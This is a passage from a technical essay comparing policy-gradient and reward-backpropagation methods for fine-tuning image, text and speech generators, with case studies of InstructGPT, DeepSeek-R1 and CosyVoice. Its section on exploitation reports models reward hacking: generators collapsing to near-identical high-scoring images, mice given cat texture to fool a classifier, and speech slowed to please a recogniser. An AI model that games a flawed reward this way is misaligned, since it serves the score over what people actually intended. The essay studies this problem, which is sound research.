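First-order estimates that use predictions are therefore most biased in the early, noisy steps, while zeroth-order estimates are noisiest in the late steps. Lee and colleagues found that existing methods compensate by giving less weight to the steps where their estimates are poor. As a result, first-order methods concentrate on late steps, and the better zeroth-order methods on early ones.

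The exact formula for the shared target averages over images from the optimal policy, whereas training uses images from the current one. Also, a deterministic sampler, such as the one DRaFT used, gives a zeroth-order method no noise to multiply, so the two estimates are comparable only when the sampling steps are random.

### What the Reward Score Matching experiments found

Lee and colleagues first compared the estimators on a two-dimensional problem where they could calculate the correct slope. First-order estimates from a one-step prediction had a large bias at high noise. Zeroth-order estimates from finished samples were unbiased but needed many more samples. When samples were scarce, a biased estimate from a partly denoised sample could be more accurate than an unbiased one from a finished sample. Subtracting the average reward reduced the error with no drawback, as a baseline does for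 language models.

They then modified one existing method at a time.

| Family | Starting method | Image generator | Reward | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order | TempFlow-GRPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Aesthetic | Pick-a-Pic |
| Zeroth-order | TempFlow-GRPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | GenEval |
| Zeroth-order | PCPO | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2.1 | HPDv2 |
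| First-order | VGG-Flow | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
| First-order | Residual ∇-DB | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |

For the zeroth-order methods, they moved the branches to the steps where extra samples would help most. GenEval tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, which the early steps mostly determine. With branches only in the first four steps, the model reached a GenEval score of 0.97, the same as TempFlow-GRPO, in about a fifth of the estimated training time. This ratio is approximate because the team did not rerun TempFlow-GRPO, but read its progress from a published graph and estimated how long it had trained.

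A modified version of the first-order methods used the reward's slope at the finished image instead of at the predicted image, and gave more weight to the early steps. To save memory, it applied that slope directly to the earlier step without passing it back through the steps in between. This shortcut is biased, much like the straight-through estimator. Reward rose substantially faster than with the original methods. Changing only the weighting worked less well, so much of the gain came from the new slope.

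Each of these comparisons is between methods of the same family. The two Stable Diffusion 1.5 experiments come closest to a direct comparison of reparameterisation and reinforcement learning, since they share an image generator and a reward, but they differ in both their training prompts and their evaluation prompts.

### Exploitation under each gradient

Clark and colleagues saw DRaFT exploit its reward in the aesthetic experiment. The images improved at first, but the model eventually produced very similar, high-scoring images whatever the starting noise. Their larger model also added elaborate detail when the prompt specified a simple style. They also deliberately tested a flawed reward, training the generator to produce images of mice that an image classifier would label as cats. It kept the shape of the mouse and gave it cat-like texture.

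Models trained with policy gradients also exploit flawed rewards. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) describes image generators whose scores rise under reinforcement learning while their images move away from human preferences and become less varied. Lee and colleagues report their zeroth-order GenEval model's scores on two measures it had not been trained on: CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and PickScore, which predicts human preferences.

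| Model | GenEval | CLIPScore | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 0.289 | 22.67 |
| After training | 0.97 | 0.316 | 22.28 |

The rise in CLIPScore suggests that the images did follow their prompts better, but their predicted appeal fell. Under PickScore's preference formula, a gap of 0.39 means that people would choose the original model's image about 60% of the time. PickScore is a learned model, so a fall in its score is weaker evidence than a fall in human ratings. Lee and colleagues suggest that GenEval favours plain images because its object detector recognises them easily.

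None of these studies compares the two families at equal reward, or at equal distance from the starting model, with people judging the images. *VARD* (2025) belongs to a related line of work that trains a value function to guide the denoising steps. It reports that its method resists reward hacking better than ReFL or last-step DRaFT, but neither of those is a policy-gradient method. The experiment also trained all of the model's weights for DRaFT instead of using LoRA, which might have limited how far the model could move.

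Measuring distance is also difficult. Lee and colleagues could not compute a KL divergence for VGG-Flow because its steps are deterministic, so they measured the average shift in each step's output instead.

### What a matched comparison might show

Direct backpropagation very likely exploits flaws in the reward after fewer reward evaluations than reinforcement learning does, because it raises the reward much faster. However, a developer can stop training earlier, so it is more useful to compare how much quality models have lost by the time they reach a given reward.

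A simple calculation suggests that the answer could depend on what the comparison holds equal. Suppose the policy outputs 16,384 numbers with standard normal noise and the reward is linear. The reparameterised gradient is then exact. The score-function gradient with the best baseline has a noise scale of 16,385, by the formula used earlier for ELF-B. After 100 updates with 64 samples each, the two policies have gained the same reward on average, but the score-function policy has moved further in random directions. Its average KL divergence from the start is larger by a factor of

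$$1+\frac{16{,}385}{64\times100}\approx3.6.$$

At equal reward, both policies have moved equally far in the direction the reward model favours, including towards its flaws, but the score-function policy has also drifted in other directions. At equal KL divergence, the reparameterised policy has a higher reward and exploits any flaw more. A study could find either method worse, depending on which of these comparisons it makes. Real image generators are not linear, and truncation biases their gradients, so the sizes of these effects may be quite different in practice.

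### Whether the objective alone decides the outcome

If training ran to the exact optimum, the choice of gradient would not matter. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, so the loss of diversity comes from the objective rather than from backpropagation. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose one image in 1,000 from the starting model is garishly oversaturated, and the reward model scores these images 5 points above all others. The optimal policy produces them 13% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 96% of the time at $\beta=0.5$.

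The available comparisons partly support this view. VARD resisted reward hacking better with its penalty than without it. *GARDO* (2025) says that the KL penalties in DPOK and Flow-GRPO prevent the worst exploitation but often slow training and discourage exploration.

*Explore or Converge?* (2026) instead attributes reward hacking to the training path, arguing that it comes from applying one final reward to every denoising step, although different steps determine different parts of the image. This is mistaken as a claim about the objective, because crediting every random step with the final reward gives the correct gradient of expected reward. If the reward model overrates oversaturated images, better credit assignment will only help the policy learn to produce them.

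The path matters when developers stop before the optimum, as they normally do. First-order methods that concentrate on late steps have more influence over texture and colour than over layout, so I expect them to find flaws in how the reward scores texture and colour first. Truncation has a similar effect, since it changes which improvements show up in the gradient. The methods also differ in what they can learn from a small batch. In the example above, 500 images from the starting model would include no oversaturated ones about 61% of the time. A score-function estimate would then contain little information about that flaw, while the slope of the reward at ordinary images might already point towards more saturation.

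Restraints that act on the path can also work. Clark and colleagues tried a KL penalty and early stopping, but got the best results by shrinking the LoRA weights after training, which moves the model part of the way back to its starting point. Developers can choose how much to shrink the weights by looking at the images, without retraining. Fixing the reward is the more direct remedy, and Clark and colleagues consider fast exploitation useful for this because developers can find the reward model's errors sooner. Developers can't detect these errors from the score alone, as the runs with CFRL's frozen critic showed.

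## What published training pipelines use, and why

InstructGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and the open recipes that followed them train text models with score-function methods, usually PPO or GRPO. Direct backpropagation through the reward model appears mainly in image and speech generation. Developers often explain their choice of reward but say much less about their choice of gradient estimator.

### InstructGPT

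InstructGPT's reward model was a neural network, so Ouyang and colleagues could in principle have differentiated the reward. The reward model and the policy both came from the GPT-3 family and shared a vocabulary. But PPO used only the reward model's score for each finished response.

The reward model's weights also served as the starting point for PPO's critic. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a critic.

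Reparameterisation through Gumbel-softmax had been available since 2016, but Ouyang and colleagues followed the method of earlier studies on summarising and continuing text. This suggests that they adopted the policy gradient from those studies rather than choosing it over reparameterisation.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models from the company DeepSeek, both trained with GRPO. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, received all its rewards from simple programs that compared its final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, ran its code against test cases and checked the format of each response. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

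DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because policies tended to exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken more computation and complicated the pipeline. This choice also ruled out reparameterisation, which needs a differentiable reward. The programs DeepSeek used to compute rewards are not differentiable, and a neural substitute would bring back the flaws that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

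The second model, DeepSeek-R1, also learned from reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times. The final stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the learned preference rewards only in the last 400 because longer use could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlpacaEval scores rose from 62.1 to 87.6 over the final stage, while AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

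The final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training added together rewards from programs, rewards from learned models and the proportion of words in the intended language. GRPO needs only the total reward, so one training loop could handle all three. Lambert likewise notes that the same policy-gradient algorithms work for learned rewards and for programs that check answers. Backpropagating through DeepSeek's helpfulness model might have been possible, since it had the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1 plus an output for the score. But reparameterisation would have covered only the learned rewards, and the other two would have needed a second method.

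### Rewards without a derivative

Many other rewards come from tools that developers cannot differentiate. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gets its reward from software that checks formal proofs about programs. *DDSynth-RL* (2026) trains a model to find the synthesiser settings that reproduce a given sound. The synthesiser is a "non-differentiable black-box renderer", and the paper gives this as a reason for using GRPO.

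A reward can give partial credit and still have no derivative, for example if it counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared this kind of reward with one that required an exact match. The word-overlap reward worked better, even when the test counted only exact matches.

A language model judge is a neural network, but its verdict usually comes as sampled text. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a judge decides whether each response to a medical question meets each criterion on a list, and a program sums the weighted yes-or-no verdicts to get the GRPO reward. A developer could instead differentiate the judge's probability of "yes". This is harder if the judge writes its reasoning first, as it does in this paper, because the gradient then has to pass through sampled words.

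The audio generator in *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) has a similar obstacle, because its reward depends on a caption that an audio-understanding model writes for each generated clip. Training uses GRPO with 16 clips for each instruction.

### Speech models trained by reward backpropagation

The clearest exceptions are Alibaba's CosyVoice speech generators. A language model turns text into speech tokens, each representing a short stretch of sound, and other networks turn the tokens into audio. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) describes DPO on pairs of recordings chosen for accurate pronunciation and similarity to the target speaker. This was slow because finding pairs with a clear winner required synthesising audio repeatedly. The paper's alternative was to feed the tokens directly to a frozen speech recogniser.

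In *CosyVoice 3*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into differentiable reward optimisation (DiffRO). Gumbel-softmax samples each speech token from the policy's probabilities. A recogniser trained on such tokens then computes the log-probability of the intended text. Training backpropagates the gradient of this log-probability through the recogniser into the policy, and also includes a KL penalty. Du and colleagues also took rewards from networks that recognise emotion or predict audio quality.

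DiffRO replaces a count of recognition errors with the log-probability of the correct word, which varies smoothly. If the recogniser gives the correct word a probability of 0.6, it already outputs that word, so the error count is zero. The log-probability is −0.51, below its maximum of zero, so training can still improve the pronunciation.

Du and colleagues said they scored tokens instead of audio because turning tokens into audio takes a lot of computation, and because the resulting voices sound so alike that it is hard to separate good examples from bad ones when training a reward model. Both reasons would apply equally to a policy gradient that scored tokens. They said they used backpropagation because it simplified training, and *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) similarly presents it as a way to do without PPO or DPO. Neither explanation relies on lower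 variance, the main theoretical advantage of reparameterisation.

Others have since used the approach for emotional speech. *HPRO* (2026) uses straight-through Gumbel-softmax with a reward model that separates what the speaker says from how they say it.

### GRPO and DiffRO on the same speech model

In *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two gradients on CosyVoice 2, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters. They calculated error rates by transcribing the generated speech.

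| Training | Chinese errors (%) | English errors (%) | Speaker similarity, Chinese | Speaker similarity, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.28 | 6.07 | 77.6 | 70.9 |
| GRPO | 3.71 | 5.97 | 77.3 | 70.3 |
| DiffRO | 3.42 | 5.69 | 77.0 | 70.0 |
| Both | 3.78 | 6.24 | 77.0 | 70.1 |
| Both, DiffRO on better samples only | 3.38 | 5.40 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| The same, with a reward for normal duration | 3.33 | 5.28 | 77.4 | 70.4 |

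DiffRO reduced Chinese errors by 20% and GRPO by 13%. GRPO deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500 steps, while DiffRO was more stable. Simply adding the two methods together gave worse results than DiffRO alone. Gao and colleagues traced this to the differentiable loss doing harm on samples that repeated tokens and never stopped. Restricting DiffRO to samples with above-average rewards solved the problem.

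This is useful evidence because the policy generates discrete tokens one at a time, as a text model does. But the methods differed in reward as well as gradient. GRPO's reward was recognition accuracy, whereas DiffRO maximised a log-probability, which can still increase when the transcript is already correct. The batch size was only 16, with groups of eight responses, and the results of Wei and colleagues suggest that GRPO benefits from larger batches. The table doesn't show variation between training runs, and several of the researchers had also worked on CosyVoice 3.

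Gao and colleagues wanted GRPO as well because some qualities are easier to measure with a rule than with a neural network. Earlier work had found that speech generators learn to produce slower speech during training because this helps the recogniser. The duration reward discourages this by penalising responses whose length is far from their group's median.

Alibaba later used the combination in a commercial speech generator. Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, trained its language model with GRPO on rewards for content, duration, diversity and rhythm, and added DiffRO only for samples with a non-negative advantage. They calculated all these rewards before producing any audio, which reduces the computation needed for each sample, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation*. In July 2026 the system ranked first on a public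 leaderboard based on blind listening tests, though its lead over the second-placed system was within the margin of error. The ranking reflects five stages of training, so it does not measure DiffRO's contribution.

### Policy gradients where the reward could be differentiated

The same system used only a policy gradient for its second network, which turns the language model's output into continuous sound features. The rewards came from networks that measure speaker similarity, recognise the words and predict audio quality. Because the features are continuous, reparameterisation would not need the Gumbel-softmax approximation used for the language model, at least for some of these rewards, but Xiang and colleagues used GRPO with added noise, as Flow-GRPO does for images. Memory use could be one reason for this choice, since the gradient would have to pass back through both the generation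 steps and the network that produces the waveform.

*AuK Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech generator trained with Flow-GRPO. Its rewards come from speech recognition, speaker verification and a learned model of speaking style.

*Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech generator that seems well suited to direct backpropagation. Its only reward comes from a learned model of human preference that uses the same audio tokens as the policy and needs no waveform. Training still uses a form of GRPO, without a KL penalty.

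| System | Algorithm | Source of reward | Gradient through the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | PPO | Model of human rankings | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GRPO | Programs, with learned models near the end | No |
| CosyVoice 3 | DiffRO | Recogniser and other audio networks | Yes |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, language model | GRPO and DiffRO | Token recogniser and measures of duration, diversity and rhythm | For the DiffRO part |
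| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, sound features | GRPO | Speaker, recognition and quality networks | No |
| StepAudio 3 Gen | GRPO | Captions from an audio-understanding model | No |
| AuK | Flow-GRPO | Recognition, speaker and style models | No |
| Fish Audio Drama 3 | GRPO variant | Model of human preference | No |

### Inference software, vocabulary and memory

Large training systems usually generate responses with specialised inference software, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients in a separate program. Gao and colleagues used SGLang to generate speech tokens, then passed them to the training program. Reparameterisation needs intermediate values that the inference software doesn't keep, whereas GRPO can work from the finished tokens and their rewards.

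DiffRO also fits this arrangement, but only because it leaves out part of the gradient. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the policy predicts each token from the tokens already generated, and Gumbel-softmax makes a new draw at every position. These draws do not feed into later predictions, so the gradient omits each token's effect on the tokens after it. Du and colleagues' formula is similar but uses the tokens of a real recording as the context.

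Taken literally, this shortcut can also produce responses that the policy would never give. Suppose the policy in the running example has generated "Good morning". Redrawing the first word gives "Hello" half of the time, but the second word still comes from the distribution for words that follow "Good". Half of the new responses would therefore be "Hello morning" or "Hello evening". Such mismatches may matter less in speech, because each CosyVoice 3 token covers only 40 milliseconds of sound.

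A difference in vocabulary between the policy and the reward model only partly explains the choice of method. InstructGPT and Fish Audio Drama 3 both used policy gradients, even though their reward models shared the policy's tokens. A mismatch adds work, but developers who want the reward model's gradient can build a reward model that shares the policy's vocabulary, as Du and colleagues did when they trained a recogniser to accept their speech tokens.

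Memory is a more serious constraint for long text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per response late in its training. With a vocabulary of 128,000, storing a weight for every possible token at every position would take 8.4 billion numbers, or about 17 gigabytes at two bytes each. Ten seconds of speech in CosyVoice 3 has 250 tokens from a vocabulary of 6,561, so the weights would take about 3 megabytes. Keeping only the most likely tokens, as SofT-GRPO does, would reduce the memory needed for text, but the program would still need the network's intermediate values.

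The full reparameterised gradient is also slow to compute. GRPO's backward pass can process all the tokens in a response in parallel. With reparameterisation, the gradient at each token depends on the gradient at the next one, so the program has to work backwards one token at a time, for up to 65,536 tokens. DiffRO's shortcut avoids this as well.

### What adoption is evidence of

These pipelines show that score-function methods work at large scale, with responses tens of thousands of tokens long and rewards from many sources, and that a Gumbel-based reward gradient can be part of training a competitive speech generator. They are much weaker evidence about which gradient would work better for text, because a technical report describes the method its developers adopted and may omit alternatives that failed or that nobody tried. For example, DeepSeek chose GRPO partly because it needs fewer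 resources than PPO, but both are score-function methods.

Existing software also favours policy gradients. Gao and colleagues describe VeRL and OpenRLHF, two widely used frameworks that combine fast inference software with separate training programs. A developer can add a new reward to such a framework by supplying a function that returns a number. Backpropagating through the reward requires changing the training program and having access to the reward model's internal calculations, so a developer might choose a policy gradient even if backpropagation would train a slightly better model.

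Developers of closed models publish little about their algorithms. Even for ChatGPT, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says only that the model was "largely known" to use a variant of PPO. Most of the detailed evidence on current systems comes from companies that publish technical reports, especially DeepSeek and Alibaba, so it may not be representative of the industry.
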